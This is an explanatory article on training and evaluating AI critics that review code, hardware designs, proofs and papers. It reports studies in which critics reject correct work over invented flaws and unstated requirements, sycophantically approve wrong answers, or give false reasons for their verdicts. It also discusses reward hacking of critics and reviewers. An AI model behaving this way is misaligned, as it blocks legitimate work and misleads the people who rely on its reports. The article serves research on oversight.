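# Training AI critics to find real flaws and not invent objections

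## What an AI critic does and the two ways it goes wrong

An AI critic is a language model that reads a piece of work and writes what is wrong with it. The work may be a program, a mathematical argument, a scientific paper or another model's answer. Programmers use critics to review code, and scientific conferences have begun to use them on submissions. Every main-track paper at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, received an AI review, as Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) note in *PRISM*, a comparison of human and AI reviewers.

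A critic can fail by approving or objecting to whatever it reads. Training can produce either habit, since both can earn reward without any real checking.

The program below should return the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, which is the largest number that divides both. It comes from QuixBugs, a public collection of small programs that each contain a known bug. In the code, `a % b` means the remainder when `a` is divided by `b`.

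```python
def gcd(a, b):
    if b == 0:
        return a
    else:
        return gcd(a % b, b)
```

Suppose three critics review it.

Critic A writes: "A clean recursive version of Euclid's algorithm, with the right stopping condition. No problems."

Critic B writes: "The recursive call has its arguments in the wrong order. `gcd(35, 21)` calls `gcd(14, 21)`, which keeps calling itself with the same arguments. The last line should return `gcd(b, a % b)`."

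Critic C writes: "The function has three serious problems. It divides by zero when `b` is 0. It also returns `a` in that case, when the answer should be 0. And it has no documentation, so nobody can maintain it safely."

B is right. `b` never changes between calls, so the function never finishes unless `b` starts at zero. B's critique is based on one that Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, wrote for this function in a test by Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* A and C are made up for illustration.

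A *criticism* is a claim that one specific thing in the work is wrong, and a critique is a set of criticisms. The *verdict* is the critic's overall judgement that the work is sound or flawed. A's verdict is wrong, and A does not report the swapped arguments. A real flaw that the critic does not report is a *miss*. C's verdict is correct, but both of its criticisms are wrong. The division by zero cannot happen, because the function returns before it reaches the remainder, and the greatest common divisor of `a` and 0 is indeed `a`. Each criticism is a *false alarm*, a reported flaw that does not exist. Papers also call this a hallucinated bug or a hallucinated issue. Phan and colleagues count a flaw as hallucinated when the critic fabricated it, misread the paper or made an unreasonable request.

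C's third criticism is true, since the function has no documentation, but it is a *nitpick*, a flaw too minor to be worth the reader's time. Because C presents it as serious, it is a *manufactured objection*, like the two false alarms. False alarms and nitpicks are not always easy to tell apart in practice. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), who trained the code critic CriticGPT in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, asked their raters about hallucinated bugs and nitpicks in a single item.

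A critic's *precision* is the share of its reported flaws that are real, and its *recall* is the share of real flaws that it reports. If the missing documentation counts as a real flaw, the function has two real flaws. B reports only the bug, so its precision is 1 and its recall is one half. C reports three flaws, of which only the missing documentation is real, so its precision is one third and its recall is also one half. Their recall differs once flaws are separated by *severity*, meaning how much a flaw matters to whether the work succeeds or its conclusion holds. Phan and colleagues compute recall separately for critical and minor flaws. The bug is the only critical flaw here, so B's recall on critical flaws is 1 and C's is 0.

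A *sycophantic critic* approves the work or softens its criticism, whatever the work's quality. An *over-critical critic* objects to good and bad work alike.

### How training shapes a critic

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, which is enough for it to write something that looks like a critique. Developers can then train it on examples. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to imitate human-written critiques in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*.

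In reinforcement learning, the model writes several critiques of the same work, and some procedure gives each one a score, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make critiques like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many rounds, the model develops habits that raise its reward. The algorithm uses only the text and its score, so whether the model traced the code or guessed matters only if it affects the score.

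For some tasks, a program can compute the score, for instance by running tests on code. No such program exists for most critiques, so developers ask people which of several critiques is better. Because training needs far more scores than people can give, developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the human ratings. They then train the critic to produce critiques with high predicted ratings. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

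Training on human ratings can go wrong both in the ratings and in the reward model that predicts them. If people prefer answers that accept a false premise, the reward model can learn to reward agreement, and training against it then amplifies the agreement. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), sycophancy grows when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward answers. The same reasoning seems to apply to traits other than agreement, so if raters took a long list of faults as a sign of diligence, training should favour long lists.

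### Why people want critics

RLHF depends on people being able to judge what a model produces, and this is getting harder. McAleese and colleagues expected that even seasoned experts would become unable to assess model output reliably. Their contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, already took about fifty minutes to review one model-written answer. Volume is a separate problem in peer review, where submissions to AAAI rose from 15,532 to 30,948 in one year, according to Phan and colleagues, and the supply of reviewers did not keep up.

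The general problem, which researchers call *scalable oversight*, is how to give a model useful feedback on tasks that people find hard to evaluate. Critics are one proposed answer. As Saunders and colleagues acknowledge, this proposal assumes that checking a criticism is easier than finding the flaw. That holds in the example, where a reader who might never have spotted the swapped arguments can confirm B's claim in a minute by working through 35 and 21.

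The assumption looks weaker for false alarms. A reader can confirm a bug with one failing input, but to dismiss a claimed bug they must be satisfied that no input fails. *ConceptRM* (2026), on AI code review, describes a risk that junior developers blindly accept invented problems while senior developers spend considerable effort disproving them. Trivial comments add to developers' workload and contribute to "alert fatigue", in which people get so many warnings that they stop paying attention to them.

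Critics also help train other models. *ReCrit* (2026) lists several methods for doing this. Some feed written critiques into another model's reinforcement learning, and some make a judge model reason before it assigns a score. In this kind of training, a person may never read the individual criticisms, and the model being trained can pick up the critic's bad habits.

Other models may also act directly on a critic's false objection. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested how agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, respond when wrongly told that their finished work is faulty. The agents damaged correct work in up to 60% of runs. The critic's own fixes can also do harm. When Farrag's reviewers rejected programs that a later check still classed as correct, 35 of the 121 fixes they proposed failed the tests or did not run.

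### Why rare flaws make false alarms dominate

A critic's false-alarm rate matters more when flaws are rare. Suppose a critic reviews 1,000 works, of which 100 are flawed. It flags 90% of the flawed works and 20% of the 900 sound ones, which gives 90 true flags and 180 false ones. If each flag counts as one reported flaw, only 90 of the 270 reported flaws are real, a precision of one third, even though the critic judges 810 of the 1,000 works correctly.

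In general, if a share *p* of works is flawed, and the critic flags a share *r* of flawed works and a share *f* of sound ones, then

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The same critic's precision would be 82% if half the works were flawed, but about 4% if only one in a hundred were. A test set with many flawed works therefore makes a critic look much better than it will in ordinary use.

A developer can also use the formula to decide where to put effort. If the critic above caught every flawed work, its precision would rise only from 33% to 36%, but halving its false alarms would raise it to 50%. For 90% of its flags to be correct, it would have to flag only about 1% of sound works.

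Current models have the same problem at lower error rates. Farrag tested six of them on short, self-contained functions. They caught about 99% of buggy programs and rejected 5.9% of correct ones, after a check that removed programs wrongly labelled correct. Farrag calculated that, at these error rates, 34.7% of all rejections would be of correct code if 10% of such programs were buggy, and 12.1% if 30% were buggy.

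### Why harshness does not cure approval

A critic can easily write approval or objections without checking anything. "Clear and technically sound" fits almost any paper, and so does "the baselines are weak and the evaluation is too narrow".

Some evidence suggests that AI reviewers do produce judgements of this kind. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) compared the scores that human reviews and fully AI-written reviews gave to papers, using a separate human review to measure each paper's quality. The AI reviews gave substantially higher scores in every quality band, and their scores barely rose with paper quality. Phan and colleagues ran five automated reviewers on 600 papers and found almost no difference between the reviews of accepted and rejected papers on their measures of review content. Human reviews did differ, but this comparison favours them because the same reviews had informed the decisions.

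Sometimes the task requires the critic to find fault whether or not there is any. Saunders and colleagues made their model write a critique even when the answer was perfect. To decide whether to ask for a critique, they used a separate score, the model's estimate of how likely the answer was to have any flaw.

A simple reward does not solve this problem. Suppose a critic earns one point for each correct verdict, and nine in ten works in the training set are flawed. A critic that always answers "flawed" earns 90% of the points without reading anything. Balancing the set lowers that to 50%, but C still earns as much as B for the review of `gcd`, since both verdicts are right. Human ratings have a different problem, because a rater who cannot check the claims has to go by how the critique reads. Training has to reward checking, which is hard to distinguish from a lucky guess unless the score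 depends on whether each criticism is true.

The tempting remedy for a sycophantic critic is to ask it to be tougher. Signal detection theory, a body of work on how observers tell signals from noise, explains why this tends to disappoint. It splits a critic's performance into two quantities. *Sensitivity*, written *d′*, is how far apart flawed and sound work look to the critic. The *criterion*, written *c*, is where the critic draws the line between them. If *H* is the share of flawed works it flags, *F* the share of sound works it flags, and *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, then

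*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A more negative *c* means a critic readier to object. The critic in the arithmetic above has a *d′* of about 2.1. If its criterion moves and its sensitivity stays put, the 1,000 works come out like this:

| Setting | Flawed works flagged (of 100) | Sound works flagged (of 900) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient | 70 | 49 | 59% |
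| As before | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| Harsher | 97 | 364 | 21% |

The harsher setting catches seven more flawed works and wrongly flags 184 more sound ones. That may be worthwhile when missing a flaw would be disastrous, but the setting does not make the critic better at telling sound work from flawed work.

Experimental results mostly fit this picture. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five AI reviewers score versions of 120 conference papers under a standard and a strict prompt. Under the strict prompt, reviewers were instructed to base high ratings on concrete evidence and not to reward presentation, so the instructions called for rigour as well as severity. The mean score fell from 6.30 to 4.93, and 95% of papers scored lower. The ranking of the papers changed much less, with a rank correlation of .862 between the two prompts, where 1 would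 mean an identical order. The strict prompt also did not make the reviewers consistently less responsive to rewording that left the science unchanged.

A critic's criterion can become stricter even when nobody asks for severity. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave five models 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant that either met all of a user's requirements or broke one. They varied only how the evidence was labelled and how much detail the assistant gave about its own checking. When the labels did not say which restaurant a review described, the models rejected 39% of correct recommendations if the assistant gave no account of its checking and 60% if it gave the most detailed one. They still caught 99% to 100% of bad recommendations, and their sensitivity hardly changed. One Alibaba model's rate of wrongful rejection rose from 58% to 96%, while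 the rates for two Anthropic models changed much less. The evidence against bad recommendations was always visible, so extra suspicion could hardly improve detection, though it might help more when flaws are better hidden. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports a similar shift towards rejection when the prompt asks for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict.

A critic's threshold for raising objections can also shift toward leniency. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) found that an earlier round of audit and repair in the conversation lowered false alarms in all 15 combinations of model and wording, with no detectable gain in the ability to tell flawed work from sound work. A hand audit of the false alarms that disappeared still found the change beneficial. Shifting the threshold can help a critic whose threshold was poorly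 set, but a drop in false alarms alone does not show that the critic has become better at identifying real flaws.

Training can have the same one-sided effect as prompting. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to keep a correct answer when a user pushed back without giving a reason. The models were answering questions, not reviewing work, but a critic faces a similar problem of when to yield and when to hold firm. On one fact-checking dataset, training a Llama model this way cut unjustified yielding by 32.9 percentage points. It also cut the rate at which the model corrected a wrong answer when shown real evidence by about 50 points, so the model had become less likely to change its answers in general. Training on examples of both unsupported pushback and real evidence worked better, but in 7 of the 16 combinations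 of model and dataset the two abilities still failed to improve together.

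## How often models miss flaws and how often they invent them

A test that contains only flawed work cannot distinguish a careful critic from one that objects to everything. More informative tests pair each flawed work with a sound version and have the critic judge them one at a time. This gives two error rates, the *false-rejection rate*, which is the share of sound works the critic calls flawed, and the *false-acceptance rate*, which is the share of flawed works it calls sound. Both rates measure only the verdict, so a critic can do well on both and still name the wrong flaw.

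### Reviewing code

Code suits this design because running a program usually shows whether it works. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) used more than 700 programming tasks from the public collections HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. They showed five models the task description with either a correct or a buggy solution and asked them to judge the solution without running it.

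Jin and Chen used three prompts. The shortest asked only whether the code met the requirement, yes or no. The second also asked for a short explanation. The third asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no. The models date from 2024 and 2025. On HumanEval, their error rates under the shortest and longest prompts were:

| Model | Correct code rejected, verdict only | Correct code rejected, with explanation and fix | Buggy code accepted, verdict only | Buggy code accepted, with explanation and fix |
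|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

Even with the shortest prompt, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs. The longest prompt raised the false-rejection rate in all 15 combinations of model and collection. On MBPP, GPT-4o rejected 184 correct programs with the shortest prompt and 451 with the longest, while the number of buggy programs it accepted fell from 19 to almost none. Much of this looks like a shift in the threshold for rejecting a program. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, has a *d′* (a measure of how well it separates correct programs from buggy ones) of about 2.0 on HumanEval under both prompts.

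Some models also let many bugs through. On QuixBugs, with the shortest prompt, Mistral Small 3.1 accepted 40% of the buggy programs and rejected 40% of the correct ones, which is not much better than chance.

The false-rejection rates may be somewhat too high. Jin and Chen treated each collection's reference solution as correct, but some task descriptions have more than one reasonable reading. A model that rejects a program based on a different reading counts as wrong. Farrag, who removed wrongly labelled programs, found a false-rejection rate of only 5.9%. Farrag also used different models and programs, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the labels.

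More recent models also lean towards rejection when they review hardware designs. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) contains 114 pairs of circuit designs in Verilog, a language for describing digital hardware. One design in each pair passes a simulation and the other fails it. In 97 pairs the faulty design is a real failed attempt by a language model, and in the other 17 engineers inserted the fault by hand.

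Mahmud tested twelve models, ranging from Llama 3.3 70B, released in late 2024, to 2026 models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Eleven of them accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty designs. Their false-rejection rates varied far more, from 1.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 58.8% for GPT-4.1, with GPT-5.4 at 28.9%. The exception, Llama 3.3 70B, accepted 26.3% of faulty designs and rejected 41.2% of correct ones. Across all twelve models, Mahmud counted 325 false rejections and 59 false acceptances.

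The best models can keep both error rates low, at least on small designs of 6 to 134 lines. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each judged about 97% of the designs correctly. More recent models were not always better. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed no faults, but it rejected 13.2% of correct designs, compared with 5.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The measured miss rates depend heavily on accurate labels. Mahmud started with 120 pairs and removed six in which the design labeled "faulty" was sound and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six pairs had produced half of the apparent misses.

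How often models miss a fault also depends on the kind of fault. Mahmud had both a real fault and an automatically planted one, such as a swapped operator, for each of 42 designs. The models missed 28 of 504 real faults but only 9 of 504 planted ones, so a benchmark of simple planted flaws can make a critic look safer than it is.

### Whether the verdict or the reasoning comes first

Jin and Chen's results seem to show that a model judges worse when it has to explain its judgment. But Mahmud's largest improvement came from asking the model for an explanation before its verdict.

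Mahmud's default prompt asked for a verdict, then a confidence level, then a short reason. The alternative prompt put the reason first and told the model to trace signals, operators and timing step by step before deciding. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, and GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, each gained 11 to 12 points. Accuracy changed little for models that already reasoned at length before answering.

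The order matters because a language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and each piece can depend only on what comes before it. An explanation written after the verdict therefore can't influence it. Jin and Chen asked for the verdict first in all three of their prompts.

Mahmud separated the effect of the order from that of the instruction by running all four combinations on the three models that had gained most. Their average accuracy was:

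| | Short reason | Step-by-step tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | 73.5% | 72.2% |
| Reason first | 81.4% | 86.7% |

When models gave the verdict first, telling them to trace the logic roughly tripled the length of their answers and did not make them more accurate. Mahmud found 15 answers in which a model contradicted its own verdict. Gemma 4, for example, labelled one design "correct", then worked through the logic and concluded that it computed the wrong function. Putting the reason before the verdict corrected all 15 answers.

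The order of the reasoning and the verdict therefore explains why reasoning helped in Mahmud's test and not in Jin and Chen's, but it does not explain why the longer prompts made Jin and Chen's models more likely to reject correct code. Mahmud's tests cannot settle this, because even the default prompt asked for a reason after the verdict, and none of the prompts asked for a fix.

Jin and Chen's figures suggest that the request for a fix, more than the request for an explanation, leads models to reject correct programs. Adding only a request for an explanation to the yes-or-no question raised false rejections in 8 of the 15 combinations, lowered them in 6 and left one unchanged. The increases came mostly from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, while Mistral Small 3.1 rejected fewer correct programs in all three collections. When the prompt also asked for a fix, the rate was higher than with the yes-or-no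 question alone in all 15 combinations. Perhaps a prompt that describes how to handle a fault suggests that there is one to find, but Jin and Chen did not test this.

Putting the reason first also makes some models accept more faulty designs. GPT-4.1's false-acceptance rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%, and GPT-4.1 mini's from 2.6% to 14.0%. Gemma 4's did not rise, and its *d′* went from about 2.1 to 2.8, so it became much better at telling faulty designs from correct ones. GPT-4.1 mini's *d′* rose only from about 1.9 to 2.0. Most of its gain came from a lower threshold for accepting designs, which improves accuracy when half the designs are correct but may not be worthwhile where missing a fault has serious consequences.

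Asking the same model repeatedly did not help. Mahmud drew five answers per design from each of three models, and all five agreed on 93% to 94% of the designs. The models mostly repeated their wrong verdicts, so a majority vote did not correct them.

### Different reviewers of the same solutions

With the same prompt and the same work to review, one model can err towards missing flaws and another towards inventing them. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Three models then reviewed the same solutions. Whenever a reviewer rejected a solution, the solver saw the critique and could revise its answer once.

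| Reviewer | Wrong solutions rejected | Correct solutions rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (the solver itself) | 85% | 35% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0% | 52% |

The solver caught the most errors when it reviewed its own work, but the gain in final accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. It also wrongly rejected 18 correct answers. It kept 15 of them anyway, and the three it changed all became wrong. The damage would have been much worse if it had acted on all 18 rejections.

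Llama 3.1 8B, which can solve almost none of these problems, accepted nearly everything. But in Jin and Chen's test, the same model rejected more than half of the correct programs in every collection, whatever the prompt, so a critic that approves almost everything in one setting can be over-critical in another.

Tanveer calls the experiment a pilot, and some details could affect the comparison. The reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution. A rate limit also cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, and Tanveer counted those as acceptances. Counting them this way lowers the share of errors the model appears to catch and may hide some false rejections.

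### Listing flaws instead of giving a verdict

Models are much worse at finding specific flaws than at reaching the right verdict. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 code modules, technical tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in Korean. Each contained five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 and three models from other developers listed the flaws they found in 900 review sessions under ten conditions.

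GPT-5.4 found 38% of the planted errors on average, and 29% of the flaws it reported matched a planted error (its precision). Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, reported fewer flaws, finding 20% of the errors with a precision of 35%. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed its own work in a fresh session, it found 27% of the errors with a precision of 31.5%.

The precision figures need some care because Song counted only planted errors as real, so a reviewer that found a genuine mistake already in the work was marked as raising a false alarm. The automatic matching could also give credit for a reported flaw that was on the right line but described something else. Even so, the best of the ten conditions found only 40% of the planted errors.

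All the models spotted wrong information more often than missing information. GPT-5.4 found 58% of the factual errors but 21% of the errors of missing functionality. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found the same weakness after planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 of them and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and Litvak had created all seven of the errors they missed by deleting information from the papers.

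### Reviewing papers

Litvak did not measure false positives, so we can't tell from the scores whether the best system was more discerning or just listed more complaints. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a benchmark that measures both detection and false positives. It uses 30 recent preprints in astrophysics and machine learning with 357 planted errors, and clean copies of the same papers as a check. Three leading models given the same prompt differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they detected.

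A "clean" copy of a paper contains no planted errors, but it may still contain errors of its own. Unlike with small programs, nobody has a supply of papers known to be sound. Published articles seem like a reasonable substitute because human reviewers have already approved them, so one could count an AI critic's demand for major revision as over-criticism.

However, publication is weak evidence that a paper needed no further revision, because human reviewers often miss flaws. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises three trials in which researchers planted errors in manuscripts and sent them to human reviewers. In the first, 221 reviewers for a medical journal found on average two of eight weaknesses, and 16% found none. In the second, 203 reviewers caught about a third of the major errors, and 68% missed that the conclusions did not follow from the results. In the third, 522 reviewers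 found on average 2.6 of nine major errors. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that only one of 79 human reviews at a machine-learning conference identified an inserted flaw.

An AI critic that asks for major changes to a published paper may be right, and the published reviews can't show whether it is. The request alone is also weak evidence, because one review can contain both true and false criticisms. Someone has to check each criticism against the paper, as experts do when they rate AI criticisms one by one.

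Evidence from actual conferences suggests leniency. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) studied reviews of papers submitted to the 2024 and 2025 editions of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. They used word frequencies to identify reviews with a substantial amount of AI-written text and compared these with other reviews, again using a separate human review to gauge each paper's quality.

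For papers that this separate reviewer had scored 3 or lower out of 10, AI-assisted reviews gave scores about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did. The gap disappeared for better papers. When AI-assisted reviews of papers with a score of 5 disagreed with the conference's final decision, they had nearly always favoured a paper that the conference rejected.

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote the fully AI-written reviews and gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7. People who use AI to write reviews seem to correct some of this leniency, or they may use it only to write up opinions they have already formed. Sharma and colleagues could not tell which.

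The same model, GPT-4o, became harsh when Sharma and colleagues changed its task, giving it the human reviews of 230 ICLR papers and asking it to make the final decisions. It accepted 44 papers, all of them among the 107 that the conference had accepted, so it picked out strong papers but was too strict. Sharma and colleagues suggest that it may lack information about how people use the rating scale in practice. For instance, an 8 officially means "accept", but reviewers tend to keep it for very good papers.

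*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that AI reviewers gave slightly higher scores and detected fewer errors when they received a manuscript's figures as well as its text. Li and colleagues' strict prompt, by contrast, lowered nearly every paper's score. These results make it hard to call language models lenient or harsh reviewers in general, so a developer has to measure both missed flaws and invented ones with the model, prompt and task that the critic will have.

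### What invented flaws look like

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 rejections of correct code by the main reason the model gave. In 48.2% of them, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without naming an input on which it would fail. In 14.1%, it held the code to a requirement that the task never stated. In 13.2%, it alleged a mistake at a boundary, such as "less than" where the code needed "less than or equal to", and in 11.7% it misread the task.

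Complaints about style or speed were rare, so most of these rejections rested on false alarms rather than nitpicks. Jin and Chen went on to show that running the models' proposed fixes against tests can expose many of these false alarms.

Mahmud's models invented requirements in hardware review too, rejecting correct designs for breaking rules about timing or reset style that were not in the specification. They also misapplied Verilog's rules and objected to constructs the language allows.

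Sometimes a model supports a false objection with specialist knowledge that does not apply. In one of Tanveer's problems, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite changed its correct answer of 17 to 7, arguing from the nine-point circle, a real result in geometry, that the number had to be smaller. In another problem, it used a formula for placing bishops on a chessboard without justifying it and got 42, but the correct answer was 38.

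A review of a paper may raise a false objection to its method. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) gives the example of a review that alleges data leakage (information from the test data reaching the training data) when the paper documents a clean split between the two. A reader who has not checked the paper could easily take this for a serious flaw.

Critics also claim that real features and tools do not exist. Song searched 1,995 false alarms from models reviewing another developer's work and attributed 187 to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer said that features or tools associated with the model that wrote the work did not exist. Song suggests that differences in training data may be responsible. Song classified the false alarms by keyword and did not validate the results, so the exact share is uncertain, but any critic whose training data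 ends before a tool comes out could plausibly make this mistake.

A critic's severity ratings do little to separate real flaws from invented ones. In Song's data, the same reviewers rated 70.0% of their correct findings major or critical, but also 54.7% of their false alarms. Some of those false alarms may be real flaws that Song had not planted, but a reader who looked only at the serious findings would still see many false ones.

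A model can also reach the correct verdict but give a false reason for it. Mahmud checked the explanations for all 1,309 faulty designs that twelve models correctly flagged. Of these explanations, 94% named the real fault, and the strongest models almost always did. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained only 41%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected one design with a faulty reset, but they blamed a legal piece of syntax and never mentioned the reset.

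Jin and Chen found a similar gap in software. When models correctly rejected buggy code, their explanations described the symptom, such as a wrong output, more than 90% of the time. The explanations named the right type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and collection. A developer who trusted the diagnosis could waste time on the wrong part of the program.

A model can also invent a justification for approval. In Tanveer's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B endorsed a solution that gave the answer 6 when the right answer was 133. It restated the solution's steps and called each one correct.

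### Counterexamples in mathematics papers

Despite the errors above, a strong critic can find many real flaws. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes one such search in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). Gehrunger and four colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, extract the main theorems from papers on arXiv, a public archive where mathematicians post work before peer review. The model then looked for explicit counterexamples, specific cases where a theorem fails. A further step verified each counterexample and classified it by severity.

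| Finding | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August to September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 39 (6%) | 2 (1.5%) |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 200 (30%) | 22 (16%) |
| Edge case: the intent is clear but the literal statement has a gap | 183 (28%) | 30 (22%) |
| No counterexample found | 234 (36%) | 83 (61%) |

These findings are stronger evidence than most criticisms because anyone with the right background can check a counterexample directly. However, the method only detects theorems that are false as stated. It would miss a flawed proof of a true theorem, so the papers in the last row may still contain errors.

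Most of what the model found was real but not very serious. In the older group, 422 papers had a counterexample, and 39 of them (9%) had a major one. Many of the edge cases would count as nitpicks if a critic presented them as reasons to reject a paper.

Gehrunger thinks the drop in the newer papers is probably partly because some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. Another possibility is that more of the recent papers contain AI-written arguments, in which errors may be harder for a model to spot. The size of the drop is uncertain because the newer group had only two major errors.

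## What disagreement and harshness among human reviewers mean for training labels

Few criticisms come with a counterexample that anyone can check. For most others, developers rely on people to supply the training labels, which are the answers that training treats as correct. This is true whether the critic learns to imitate human reviews or to earn high ratings.

A critic trained on human reviews or ratings learns the errors in them. If reviewers tend to overlook a certain kind of flaw, a critic that imitates them learns to overlook it too. If raters credit a false alarm because they cannot tell that it is false, a reward model trained on their ratings learns to credit it too. *FLAWS*, a benchmark of errors in scientific papers (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), cites a randomised trial in which people rating reviews tended to favour style over substance.

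### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who does the reviewing. In 2014 the organisers sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that 166 papers completed both reviews and that the committees disagreed on 43 of them. One committee accepted 43 of the 166, and the other rejected 21 of those, or about half. With so few acceptances, this estimate is rough, and a second committee might have agreed with anywhere from 38% to a little over 60% of them.

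The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment on a larger scale, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) analysed 882 papers from it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* Reviewers did not know about the experiment, but the submitting authors did, and they answered each set of reviews separately. The committees disagreed on 203 papers (23.0%). When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time. If both committees had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%.

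Some authors put more effort into replying to whichever committee had given them better scores, which may have skewed the results somewhat. But borderline papers and half-hearted replies don't explain all the disagreement, because on 24 papers the two committees reached opposite decisions and each was unanimous.

Labels for the very best papers were the least reliable. One committee picked 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other picked 25, with three in common. A critic trained on such labels would learn little about recognising outstanding work.

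### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can make useless labels look good. The two 2021 committees agreed on 77% of the papers, but a critic that rejected every paper without reading it would have matched either committee about as often, because each rejected roughly 77% of them.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one uses each answer, then

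κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The 2014 decisions make a convenient example:

| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 | 122 |
| Total | 43 | 123 | 166 |

The committees both accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101, so they agreed on 123 of 166, or 74.1%. By chance, they would both have accepted 43 × 44 / 166 = 11.4 papers and both rejected 123 × 122 / 166 = 90.4, together 61.3% of the total. Kappa is therefore (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613), or about 0.33. The 2021 decisions give 0.34, and the critic that rejects everything gets 0.

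Kappa can be low even when raters are careful and usually agree. Suppose two raters each judge 90% of flawed works and 90% of sound works correctly, and make their mistakes independently. They review 1,000 works, first from a pile in which half are flawed and then from one in which only 5% are:

| | Half the works flawed | 5% of the works flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "flawed" | 410 | 50 |
| Only one says "flawed" | 180 | 180 |
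| Both say "sound" | 410 | 770 |
| Raw agreement | 82% | 82% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 76% |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0.25 |

The raters are equally skilled in both columns, but most of their agreement in the second is about sound works, which they would mostly have called sound anyway. The low kappa still matters for a developer who wants labels for flaws, because each rater flags 140 works in the second column and only 45 of them are flawed.

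Journal reviewers agree less than the NeurIPS committees did. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean kappa of 0.17. In studies of numerical scores, the mean *intraclass correlation* was 0.34, meaning that roughly a third of the variation in scores came from differences between the manuscripts. Larger studies found less agreement, so true agreement may be lower than these averages.

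The pattern also holds for research grants. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The intraclass correlation for a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. A funder would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to raise the reliability of the average score to 0.75, which is commonly considered good, but the funders used three to five. Reviewers picked for their knowledge of the subject disagreed roughly 15% more, perhaps because they noticed more issues on which informed people differ.

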